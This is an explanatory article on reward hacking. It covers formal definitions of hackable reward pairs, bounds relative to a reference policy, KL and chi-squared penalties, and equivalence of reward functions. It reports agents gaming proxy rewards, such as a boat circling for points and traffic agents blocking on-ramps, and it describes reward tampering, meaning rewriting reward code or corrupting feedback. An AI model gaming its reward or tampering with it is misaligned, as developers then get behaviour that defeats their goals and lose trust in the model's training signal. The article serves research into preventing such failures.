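# Reward hacking and how to compare reward functions before using a learned objective

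## Reward functions, learned rewards and optimisation

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Reward hacking is a failure in which the agent scores well on the reward its designers chose to represent their goal but does badly at the goal itself. Many developers now learn the reward from human behaviour or judgements instead of writing it by hand. A learned reward is an estimate, so it has errors, and the practical question is whether anyone can find the harmful ones before a system trained on the reward is deployed.

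*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes reward hacking by an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. OpenAI had assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

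The designers wanted the agent to finish the race quickly, and a reward function that expressed this would be the *true reward*. The agent instead optimised the game's score, which was a *proxy reward*. DeepMind (2020) describes the target points as a shaping reward (one given along the way to make a task easier to learn) that changed the optimal behaviour.

### Policies, values and visit counts

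Researchers usually describe such problems as Markov decision processes. A *state* is the situation at one moment (the positions of the boat and the targets, say), and an *action* is something the agent can do in it. The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state after each action. A *reward function* R attaches a number to each step the agent takes: to a state, an action and the state that follows. A *policy* π is the agent's rule for acting, which gives each action a probability in each state. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that the *return* of one run is

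G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and the *value* of a policy, J(π), is its expected return.

In a fixed environment one can average the reward over the possible next states and treat R as a function of state and action alone. (The average depends on the transition function, so the same R may average out differently in another environment.) The *visit counts* of a policy then measure how often, with discounting, it takes each action in each state: F(s,a) is the expected sum of γᵗ over all the times t at which the agent is in state s and takes action a. Every such visit earns R(s,a), discounted by the same γᵗ. If one groups the rewards by state and action instead of by time, the value becomes

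J(π) = Σ R(s,a) × F(s,a),

with the sum running over all states and actions. Value is therefore linear in the visit counts. The reward function supplies the weights, and the policy enters only through its counts. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, rest their main results on this fact.

For example, in a toy boat race with invented numbers, a boat at the mouth of a lagoon can either circle, which earns 1 point and brings it back to the mouth, or race, which earns 5 points and ends the run. With γ = 0.9, a policy that always circles has a visit count of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 for circling, so its value is 10. A policy that races at once has a count of 1 for racing and a value of 5. A policy that circles with probability 10/11 at each step and otherwise races has counts of 5 for circling and 0.5 for racing, which give it a value of 7.5. Both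 its counts and its value are halfway between those of the other two policies.

Now suppose the true reward gives 5 for racing and 0 for circling. The visit counts stay the same because they depend only on the policy and the environment. Only the weights change, so the values become 0 for circling, 5 for racing and 2.5 for the mixture.

The *policy ordering* of a reward function ranks all policies by their value under that function. In the toy race, the score and the true reward order the three policies in opposite ways. An ordering doesn't show how much better one policy is than another. *Regret* measures this as the true return lost by following one policy rather than a better one, usually the best available. The circling policy has a regret of 5.

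Language models fit the same scheme in a simpler form. Many training methods treat a prompt x as the state and the whole response y as a single action that ends the episode (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The return is then one number, r(x,y), and the visit count of a prompt and response is the probability of the prompt times the probability that the policy gives that response.

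### Learning a reward from people

For many tasks, nobody knows how to write down the true reward. A robot that should scramble an egg, for example, needs a reward computed from its own sensors. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that a simple approximation will often produce behaviour that scores highly on the reward function without doing what the person wants.

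One remedy is to infer the reward from demonstrations, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. It needs an assumption about how a demonstrator's behaviour depends on the reward. A popular choice is the maximum entropy model, in which the probability of a trajectory τ (one run of states and actions) grows exponentially with its return:

P(τ | R) ∝ exp(R(τ)).

The demonstrator mostly does well under this model but sometimes errs, and errors that lose a lot of reward are much rarer than errors that lose little. The learner looks for a reward function that makes the recorded demonstrations probable. If it starts with a prior over reward functions, it can update that prior by Bayes' rule. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) describes the same inference for working out what a trained agent is pursuing. It also notes the well-known difficulty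 that the demonstrations may not determine the true reward. A skipper who sails straight to the finish could be acting on a reward for finishing, for speed or for reaching the far end of the map.

Demonstrations also require someone who can perform the task. Comparing two attempts is often easier. Christiano and colleagues had contractors watch pairs of video clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long, and pick the better clip, which took three to five seconds per pair. The researchers trained a neural network to predict these choices and trained a policy on the rewards the network predicted. As the policy changed, the contractors compared new clips of its behaviour. Each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and the feedback covered less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment.

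The link between rewards and choices in this work is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. For two responses to the same prompt it reads

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For video clips, r is the sum of the rewards over the clip. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73 percent and a lead of 2 about 88 percent, much as a difference in Elo points predicts who will win a game of chess. To fit the model, one minimises the average of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over the data, where y_w is the response the person preferred and y_l the other. For language, the *reward model* is usually itself a language model whose last layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number.

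The formula uses only differences in reward, so preference data cannot determine the reward's absolute level. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that adding to r any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged.

The model also makes assumptions about people that are not strictly true. Its basic form assumes that all annotators share one underlying reward, but real annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, and Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring this can bias the estimate. It also implies that annotators almost never make mistakes when one option is much better. Christiano and colleagues did not expect their contractors to be that reliable, so they assumed a 10 percent chance that any given answer was random.

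Some developers replace the human judges with another AI model, or replace the whole reward model with an automatic checker such as a set of unit tests. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that all of these are still proxies, because an AI judge passes its blind spots on to the model being trained, and a checker that looks only at final answers cannot distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess.

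### Putting the learned reward to use

Developers usually use a learned reward to train a policy with reinforcement learning. The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

*Best-of-n sampling* draws n responses to a prompt, scores them with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. This optimises the learned reward without changing the policy. A larger n strengthens the optimisation, making the sample more likely to contain an excellent response but also more likely to contain one that the reward model badly overrates.

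Developers who train a language model on a learned reward commonly add a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving away from a reference policy π₀, which is typically the model as it stood before this stage of training. For each prompt they maximise

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over responses drawn from π, and β is the penalty per unit of divergence. The objective penalises divergence because the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, which came from the reference policy or a similar one.

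This problem has an exact solution. The best policy is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward,

π′(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues give the proof, which is short. Take the logarithm of the formula and solve for the reward: r(x,y) = β log(π′(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Put this in place of r in the objective. The terms in π₀ cancel, and what remains is

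β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π′).

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π′, so π′ is the optimum.

The optimal policy depends exponentially on reward divided by β, so a small β magnifies differences in reward. If two responses are equally probable under the reference policy and one has a reward 1 higher, the optimal policy gives that response about 7 times as often as the other when β = 0.5, and about 22,000 times as often when β = 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising forum posts. The ratio is the same whether the extra point of reward reflects real quality or a mistake in the reward model. The penalty does guarantee that a response with zero probability under π₀ keeps zero probability, however high its reward. The penalty is also not linear in the visit counts, so a result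 that relies on the linearity of value does not automatically carry over to penalised training.

The same formula lets developers fit the policy directly to the preference data, without a separate reward model, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). This works because the reward equals β log(π′/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. The learned reward is still implicit in the ratio between the trained policy and the reference.

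To *deploy a learned objective* is to use it to train a system that will act in the world, or to select such a system or its outputs. The reward model itself may stay on the developer's computers. A company deploys the objective if it trains a chat assistant on a reward model and releases the assistant, or if it uses the reward model's scores to choose which of several assistants to release. The CoastRunners agent acted only in a video game, which is why OpenAI could treat its behaviour as harmless.

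### Reward hacking and its neighbours

Researchers in this field use terms loosely. Wang and colleagues list reward gaming, overoptimisation, specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation and reward tampering as synonyms or close relatives of reward hacking. Some of these differ in ways that determine whether comparing reward functions could help.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes *reward hacking* as an agent doing well by the proxy reward and poorly by the true reward. Formal definitions are stricter and differ from one another. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) includes cases where the reward is reasonable but the agent exploits a bug in the environment. It acknowledges that the boundary between flawed rewards and flawed environments is fuzzy, since rewards and environments jointly specify a task.

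*Reward tampering* occurs when an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward, for example by rewriting the program that computes the reward or corrupting the feedback used to train it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this from gaming a reward function, which is what the boat did. Skalse and colleagues count tampering as a special case of hacking, arguing that a reward function could in principle penalise it if the state records its effects. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) instead treats it as a kind of goal misgeneralisation.

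*Overoptimisation* is a pattern in which the true reward first rises with the proxy during optimisation, then falls while the proxy keeps rising.

In *goal misgeneralisation*, the policy competently pursues something other than the reward it trained on. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* that this can happen even when the specification is correct and the agent receives correct feedback throughout training. A flawed reward and a misgeneralised goal can also occur together. In CoinRun, comparing the training reward with the true reward would have found no difference, because they were the same.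 More varied training helped, and the agents became much better at pursuing the coin when it was placed randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels.

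## What counts as reward hacking

Proofs about reward hacking need a definition that specifies how badly an agent must do by the true reward, and compared with what. Researchers have proposed two main formal definitions, which classify some quite simple cases differently.

### Hackable pairs

Skalse and colleagues, who published the first formal definition, describe a relation between two reward functions and not a kind of behaviour. Fix an environment and a set of policies. The reward functions R₁ and R₂ are *hackable* if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

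J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy and the true reward are *unhackable* if changing the policy in a way that raises the proxy return never lowers the true return. The true return may stay the same, because the definition allows two policies to have equal returns under one function and different returns under the other.

A pair of reward functions is unhackable if the two are *equivalent*, meaning they order the policies the same way. It is also unhackable if either function is *trivial*, meaning it gives every policy in the set the same value, because a trivial function cannot conflict with any other. The interesting question is whether any other pairs are unhackable.

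Skalse and colleagues use a cleaning robot to show that some incomplete proxies are unhackable. The robot chooses which of three rooms to clean and earns the sum of their rewards, listed in the order attic, bedroom, kitchen. Suppose the true reward is [1, 1, 1] and the designers forget the kitchen, so that the proxy is [1, 1, 0]. This pair is unhackable because a set of rooms that scores higher on the proxy does so by at least 1, and counting the kitchen adds at most 1 to the other set's score, so the first set's true reward is never lower. If the designers mention only the attic, the proxy is [1, 0, 0] and the pair is hackable. Cleaning only the attic then scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (1 against 0), but has a lower true reward (1 against 2).

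Designers may also list every room but overlook differences in the rooms' value. Suppose the true rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are [1, 1.5, 2] and the proxy is [1, 1, 1], which counts rooms. The two least valuable rooms are together worth 2.5, more than any single room, so a higher count always means a higher true value and the pair of reward functions is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the pair is hackable, because the attic and bedroom together have a higher count than the kitchen but a lower true value.

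Roughly, it is safe to leave details out if together they matter no more than the least important detail kept. Skalse and colleagues found no simpler rule that covers every case than checking all pairs of room sets for a reversal, which requires the true reward.

The paper also defines a one-way version. A proxy is a *simplification* of the true reward if it turns at least one strict preference into a tie, never reverses a preference and never breaks a tie. The room-counting proxy is a simplification of [1, 1.5, 2], because all eight sets of rooms have different true values and the proxy makes some of them equal without reversing any preference. The proxy [1, 1, 0] is not a simplification of [1, 1, 1], because the attic and kitchen tie under the true reward but not under the proxy.

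### Why unhackable proxies are so rare

So far the robot has picked one set of rooms with certainty. If it can choose at random, the unhackable pair with true reward [1, 1, 1] and proxy [1, 1, 0] becomes hackable. A robot that always cleans the attic earns 1 by both. A robot that cleans the bedroom and kitchen nine times out of ten, and otherwise does nothing, earns 0.9 by the proxy and 1.8 by the true reward. The first robot therefore does better by the proxy but worse by the true reward.

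The same thing happens in every environment. The proof is easiest for *non-stationary* policies, whose choices can depend on everything that has happened so far. Such a policy can in effect pick one of two plans at random at the start of a run and then follow it throughout. Suppose R₁ and R₂ are unhackable over all these policies and neither is trivial.

1. Some policy π⁺ is best by both. To find it, take the policies with the highest J₁ and pick one with the highest J₂ among them. Any policy with a still higher J₂ would have a lower J₁, which would make the pair hackable. By the same reasoning, some policy π⁻ is worst by both.
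2. Let π_λ follow π⁺ with probability λ and π⁻ otherwise. Its value is λJ(π⁺) + (1 − λ)J(π⁻) under either reward function. Since neither function is trivial, both values rise steadily as λ goes from 0 to 1.
3. Take any policy π. Exactly one mixture, π_α, has the same J₁ as π, and exactly one, π_β, has the same J₂.
4. If α were smaller than β, the mixture halfway between them would have a higher J₁ than π and a lower J₂. If α were larger, the reverse would hold. Either way the pair would be hackable, so α = β.
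5. Each policy therefore has a single number α that fixes its place in both orderings, and the two reward functions are equivalent.

The argument in fact shows that J₂ is a positive multiple of J₁ plus a constant.

Reinforcement learning usually produces *stationary* policies, which depend only on the current state, so an agent following one cannot toss a coin once and keep acting on the result. In a hallway, an agent that could do this would walk to one end, while an agent that tosses a coin at every step wanders back and forth. Skalse and colleagues therefore work with visit counts.

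Their theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. They prove that the visit counts of the policies in such a neighbourhood fill a solid region, so any small change in the counts that the environment permits corresponds to some policy. Because value is linear in the counts, the points with the same J₁ as a given policy form a flat surface through the region, and so do the points with the same J₂. If the two surfaces cross at an angle, a wedge between them contains points where J₁ is higher and J₂ is lower than at the crossing. Some policy lies in that wedge because the region is solid, so the pair is hackable. An unhackable pair must therefore have surfaces that coincide, with both values rising on the same side. Linearity also makes all surfaces of equal value parallel,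 so agreement in one small neighbourhood extends to every policy and the two functions are equivalent.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reaches the same result in a different way, by examining how each value changes with the action probabilities. If some small adjustment to those probabilities raises one value and lowers the other, the pair is hackable. If no such adjustment exists anywhere, the orderings are the same. The proof does not require value to be linear in the reward, and it covers agents that plan with an inaccurate model of their environment.

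Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem applies even if we ignore bad policies, which competent training should not produce. Suppose we keep only policies whose return is within some ε of the best. Slightly changing an optimal policy's action probabilities changes its return only slightly, so however small ε is, the set contains a small neighbourhood around that policy, and the theorem applies. It also applies to nearly deterministic policies, which in each state take one action with probability at least δ, for some δ below 1.

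With a finite set of policies, however, a nontrivial reward function can be unhackable with respect to the true reward without being equivalent to it. Gradually changing the true reward into its negative eventually reverses every strict preference between policies. When the first strict preference becomes a tie, none has yet reversed, so the reward function at that point is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that the path can be chosen to avoid trivial reward functions.

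*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a slip in this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, a non-trivial proxy either agrees with the true reward or reverses it. The same is true of the toy boat race, even though it has infinitely many policies, because their visit counts all lie on a line between those of always circling and those of racing immediately.

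A developer who uses a reward model to choose among five finished assistants has a finite set of options, so a safe and non-trivial proxy may well exist. But the proof constructs that proxy from the true reward, so it gives no reason to expect the same of a reward fitted to data. Simplifications can be even rarer. In one environment with two states and two actions, the four deterministic policies have 24 strict orderings. Skalse and colleagues found that reward functions can produce only 12 of these, and that in each of the 12, exactly one pair of policies can be made equal without making all four equal.

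### Is the definition too strict?

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and so unsafe to optimise without further checks. They add that a reward function for a narrow task will be hackable with respect to one that expresses broad human values, which undermines the hope of specifying small tasks safely. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating it before deployment.

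"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls its own definition "arguably too strict", mainly because it is symmetric. A pair of reward functions counts as hackable if some policy has a low proxy return and a high true return, even if training on the proxy would probably never find that policy. The paper's example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. It makes an exception for simple policies of this kind, because training might pass through one early on and lead developers to trust the proxy before the true return fell.

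The definition also does not account for how likely training is to reach either policy, or how much true return is at stake. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* objects that knowing a pair is hackable is not enough to determine whether the trained policy performs well or badly. For example, the cleaning robot's true reward [1, 1.5, 3] and proxy [1, 1, 1] form a hackable pair, yet a robot that maximises the proxy cleans all three rooms, which also maximises the true reward.

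Skalse and colleagues accept this too, and write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". They assume nothing about the course of training because deep reinforcement learning is poorly understood, often stops at suboptimal policies and can jump suddenly to new behaviour. They suggest that later work could count a reversal only if the true returns differ by more than some ε, or weight each reversal by the chance that training encounters it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the ε idea to inaccurate models of the environment, and proves that an agent can avoid reversals larger than ε if it plans over a short enough horizon.

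The test is too strict to help a developer choose between flawed reward models. When all policies are considered, a learned reward passes only if it is trivial or orders policies exactly as the true reward does, so a slightly flawed reward model and a badly flawed one would both fail.

### Hacking relative to a reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from two requirements for a definition of reward hacking. The definition should exclude reward functions that were never sensible proxies, such as the negative of the true reward. Training on that gives terrible results, but nobody would call it hacking. The definition should also distinguish hacking from merely mediocre performance.

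The definition meets both requirements by using a reference policy π₀, such as a model of ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A proxy is *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over states and actions sampled in proportion to how often π₀ visits them. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than π₀, which means the designers would have done better to keep π₀.

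One test case is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary driving because faster traffic shortens commutes. An agent trained on average speed learned to block the highway on-ramps. Cars already on the highway then moved freely and raised the average, while those on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on an on-ramp, so the correlation under ordinary driving did not reveal this problem.

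*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition in one of its proofs and calls it less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. If training raises the proxy return but leaves the true return below that of π₀, the two reward functions rank π₀ and the trained policy in opposite ways. In such cases, hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it implies a hackable pair, but a hackable pair can exist without hacking in their sense.

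### A lower bound on the true return

The new definition also yields a guarantee. Multiply the visit counts of each policy by 1 − γ, so that they add up to 1, and call the results μ for the trained policy and μ₀ for π₀. Rescale returns in the same way. Write J and σ for the return and standard deviation of the true reward, and J̃ and σ̃ for those of the proxy, with both standard deviations taken under π₀. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

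[J(π) − J(π₀)] / σ ≥ (1/r) × { [J̃(π) − J̃(π₀)] / σ̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²) },

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the visit counts, the sum of (μ − μ₀)²/μ₀ over all states and actions. The left-hand side is the true improvement over the reference policy. The right-hand side is the proxy improvement minus a charge for behaving differently from π₀.

To prove the bound, let Z and Z̃ be the true and proxy rewards, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under π₀. The part of the proxy that the true reward does not account for is Z̃ − rZ, which has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under π₀. Under the trained policy, its mean is the sum of (Z̃ − rZ)(μ − μ₀), which is at most √(1 − r²) × √χ² by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The proxy improvement can therefore exceed r times the true improvement by at most this amount, and rearranging gives the bound.

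For example, suppose that r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, so the bound subtracts 0.6 from the proxy improvement. A policy that improves the proxy by 0.9 standard deviations is certain to improve the true reward by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38. If another policy changes its behaviour just as much but improves the proxy by only 0.5 standard deviations, the bound is −0.125, so that policy could be worse than the reference.

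The theorem requires the trained policy to do only things that π₀ sometimes does, because the correlation gives no information about the rewards for anything else. The bound can also be unhelpful. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy beats π₀ on both rewards, yet no policy has a bound above zero. A developer who relied on the bound in such an environment would avoid hacking but have no reason to move away from π₀.

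The usual KL penalty compares the probabilities of actions. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for comparing visit counts instead, because small changes in action can add up to large changes in how often an agent visits each state. In their simulator of diabetes treatment, one policy chose doses similar to the reference policy's but slightly lower on average, and over time the patient's glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range.

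They also prove that none of a very broad class of penalties on action probabilities, which includes KL, can guarantee an improvement in every environment. In their counterexample, an agent can leave a good state only for a bad one, from which it cannot return, and the proxy ranks the bad state above the good one. The reference policy leaves the good state with probability 1 percent at each step and the hacking policy with probability 2 percent, so their action probabilities are almost identical. But with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the good state's share of the discounted time in these two states falls from a half to about a third.

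The argument for using chi-squared instead of KL is that it penalises unfamiliar behaviour much more heavily. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio μ/μ₀, while chi-squared averages the ratio minus 1. If the trained policy does something 1,000 times as often as the reference, that behaviour contributes about 7 to KL and 999 to chi-squared, before weighting by how often it occurs.

For a language model that gives one response to one prompt, a divergence computed from action probabilities equals the same divergence computed from visit counts, so only the choice between KL and chi-squared matters. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the action-probability and visit-count divergences to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

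### The experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in the traffic simulator and four other environments. In a pandemic simulator, the proxy omitted the political damage from lockdowns, and in the diabetes simulator, it prioritized the cost of insulin over the patient's health. In a language-model task, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one was the true reward. In a small grid world, a robot earned true reward for watering tomatoes, and the proxy gave extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appeared to be watered.

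In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, and training on the proxy alone lowered the true return below the reference policy's. To penalise differences in visit counts, the researchers trained a second network to distinguish the two policies' states and actions and used its output to estimate the ratio μ/μ₀. The table gives the median true return over five training runs, at the best penalty strength they tried. Higher is better, and the traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

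| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Diabetes | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, chi-squared on visit counts | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

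The evidence for visit counts is strongest in the diabetes simulator. KL on actions gave no improvement there, while the chi-squared penalty closed about 86 percent of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, the chi-squared penalty closed only about 11 percent of the gap, and a KL penalty on visits to states did better, at −10.24. For the language model, chi-squared beat KL by 0.13, less than the 0.27 spread between KL runs. The "true" reward in that task was also a stand-in, and the researchers did not train on it directly because they found that a policy could hack it too.

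A more serious limitation, according to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026), is that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty strength by looking at the true return, which a developer who doesn't know the true reward cannot do. The second network also had too little training, so some policies still visited states and actions that the reference policy never reached.

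Liu, Sun and Zheng instead work out the exact worst case over all true rewards with a given correlation to the proxy, and train against that. In the numerical example above, this raises the guaranteed improvement from about 0.38 to 0.46. Their policies had better worst-case returns than the earlier method's, as expected, since they were trained for that. Their method still needs a value for r, and they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose one. They picked values between 0.3 and 0.9 by a search in each environment.

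### Two verdicts on one robot

The cleaning robot's true reward [1, 1.5, 3] and proxy [1, 1, 1] are a hackable pair, but optimising the proxy need not lead to hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it. If the reference policy tosses a fair coin to decide whether to clean each room, the two rewards have a correlation of about 0.91. The robot that maximises the proxy cleans the whole house and earns a true return of 5.5, against 2.75 for the reference policy, so no hacking occurs under their definition.

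Now suppose the kitchen takes so long that the robot can clean either the kitchen or both the attic and bedroom. The proxy-maximising robot cleans the attic and bedroom, for a true return of 2.5. The reference policy cleans the kitchen 80 percent of the time, cleans the other two rooms 10 percent of the time and otherwise does nothing. It has a higher true return of 2.65, and the correlation is about 0.62, so this now counts as reward hacking under both definitions.

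But if the reference policy cleans the kitchen only 60 percent of the time and does nothing 30 percent of the time, its true return is 2.05. The correlation is still positive, and the trained robot no longer counts as hacking. Yet the robot behaves as before, and its regret is still 0.5. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, then, a weak reference policy can keep a robot from counting as hacking even when the proxy leads it to choose the wrong rooms.

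## When two reward functions are equivalent

If a proxy ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, the pair is not hackable, even if the two functions give very different numbers. A useful comparison must therefore ignore differences that don't change the ranking. In a fixed environment, all such differences come from positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution.

### Three changes that preserve the ordering

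*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number. This multiplies every policy's value by that number too, so the ordering of policies stays the same.

*Potential shaping* gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for each step to

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed this as a way to reward an agent along the way without changing which policies are optimal. To see why it works, add up the extra rewards along a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

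[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). These terms cancel, as do the matching terms at every later state. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains, and γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows. Shaping therefore changes the return of every run by −Φ(s₀). The policy does not control the starting state, so every policy's value changes by the same amount.

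The points for hitting targets in CoastRunners did not have this form, because the boat could keep collecting them by circling. A designer could use a potential that rises as the boat nears the finish line and is zero there. The extra rewards would add up to −Φ(s₀) whether the boat circled or finished. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to rewards that do not come from a potential, and gave methods for building potentials from distances and subgoals.

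Adding a constant c to the reward for every step is also potential shaping if runs never end, with Φ equal to c/(γ − 1) in every state. If runs can end, the potential has to be zero at the end, and adding a constant can reverse the ordering of policies. In the toy boat race, adding 1 to the true reward for every step before the end raises the value of racing from 5 to 6 and the value of circling forever from 0 to 10.

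For a language model that answers a prompt once, shaping amounts to adding a number that depends only on the prompt.

*S′-redistribution* changes how the reward for an action depends on the next state S′ but keeps its average the same:

E[R′(s,a,S′)] = E[R(s,a,S′)] for every state s and action a.

A policy's value depends only on the average reward for each state and action, so the rewards for individual transitions can change without affecting any policy's value if those averages stay the same. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, one can add 10 to the reward for reaching one and subtract 10 from the reward for reaching the other. The reward for a transition that never happens can change by any amount.

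Equivalent reward functions can still differ in how quickly an agent learns from them. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora studied learners that keep a running estimate of the return from each action. He proved that giving such a learner shaping rewards leads to the same updates as adding the potential to its initial estimates. A good potential therefore speeds up learning as better initial estimates would, but ranking policies doesn't reveal this difference.

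### Why Euclidean distance fails

In one example, the environment has two states, 0 and 1, and the agent's action determines the next state. The discount factor is 0.5, and the reward function R₁ gives a reward of 1 for entering or staying in state 1. R₂ is R₁ shaped with the potentials Φ(0) = 0 and Φ(1) = 4, and R₃ is R₁ multiplied by −0.1.

| Reward | Stay in 0 | Move from 0 to 1 | Move from 1 to 0 | Stay in 1 |
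|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| R₂ | 0 | 3 | −4 | −1 |
| R₃ | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

Under R₂, an agent in state 1 does better to stay there than to move to state 0, even though staying gives a reward of −1 per step in state 1 and 0 in state 0. Leaving state 1 gives a reward of −4, while staying forever gives a discounted total of −(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = −2.

Suppose the agent starts in state 0. Under R₁, staying there is worth 0, alternating between the states is worth about 1.33, and moving to state 1 and staying there is worth 2. R₂ gives the same values. If the agent starts in state 1, every value is 4 lower under R₂ than under R₁, so the ordering is still the same. R₃ reverses the ordering.

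Euclidean distance, the obvious way to compare reward functions, can be misleading. It treats each function as a list of numbers and takes the square root of the sum of squared differences. R₂ is √(0² + 2² + 4² + 2²), or about 4.9, from R₁, while R₃ is only about 1.6 from R₁. A developer who chose the closer function would choose R₃, even though it gets every comparison backwards.

Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that multiplying a reward function by a large positive constant can move it arbitrarily far from the original without changing how it orders policies. Multiplying it by a tiny ε and by −ε gives two functions that are arbitrarily close but order policies in opposite ways.

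Rescaling each list to length 1 before measuring removes the effect of positive scaling but not of shaping. After rescaling, R₁ and R₂ are still about 1.2 apart, out of a maximum of 2. A function that gives a reward of 1 for moving from state 0 to state 1 and nothing for staying there is closer to R₁, at about 0.77, but has a different best policy, because alternating is worth 1.33 under it and staying in state 1 is worth 1. Better methods first replace each function with a standard member of its class of equivalent functions before measuring distance, a step called canonicalisation.

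### Exactly when two orderings agree

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order in a given environment if and only if some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution turns one function into the other. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can reach every state.

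These changes preserve the ordering of policies. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) proves in two stages that no other changes do. Suppose R and R′ order all policies the same way. Because value is linear in the visit counts, J′ must equal aJ + b for some positive a and some constant b. Scaling R by a, then shaping it with a potential of −b in the starting states and 0 elsewhere, makes the two value functions identical.

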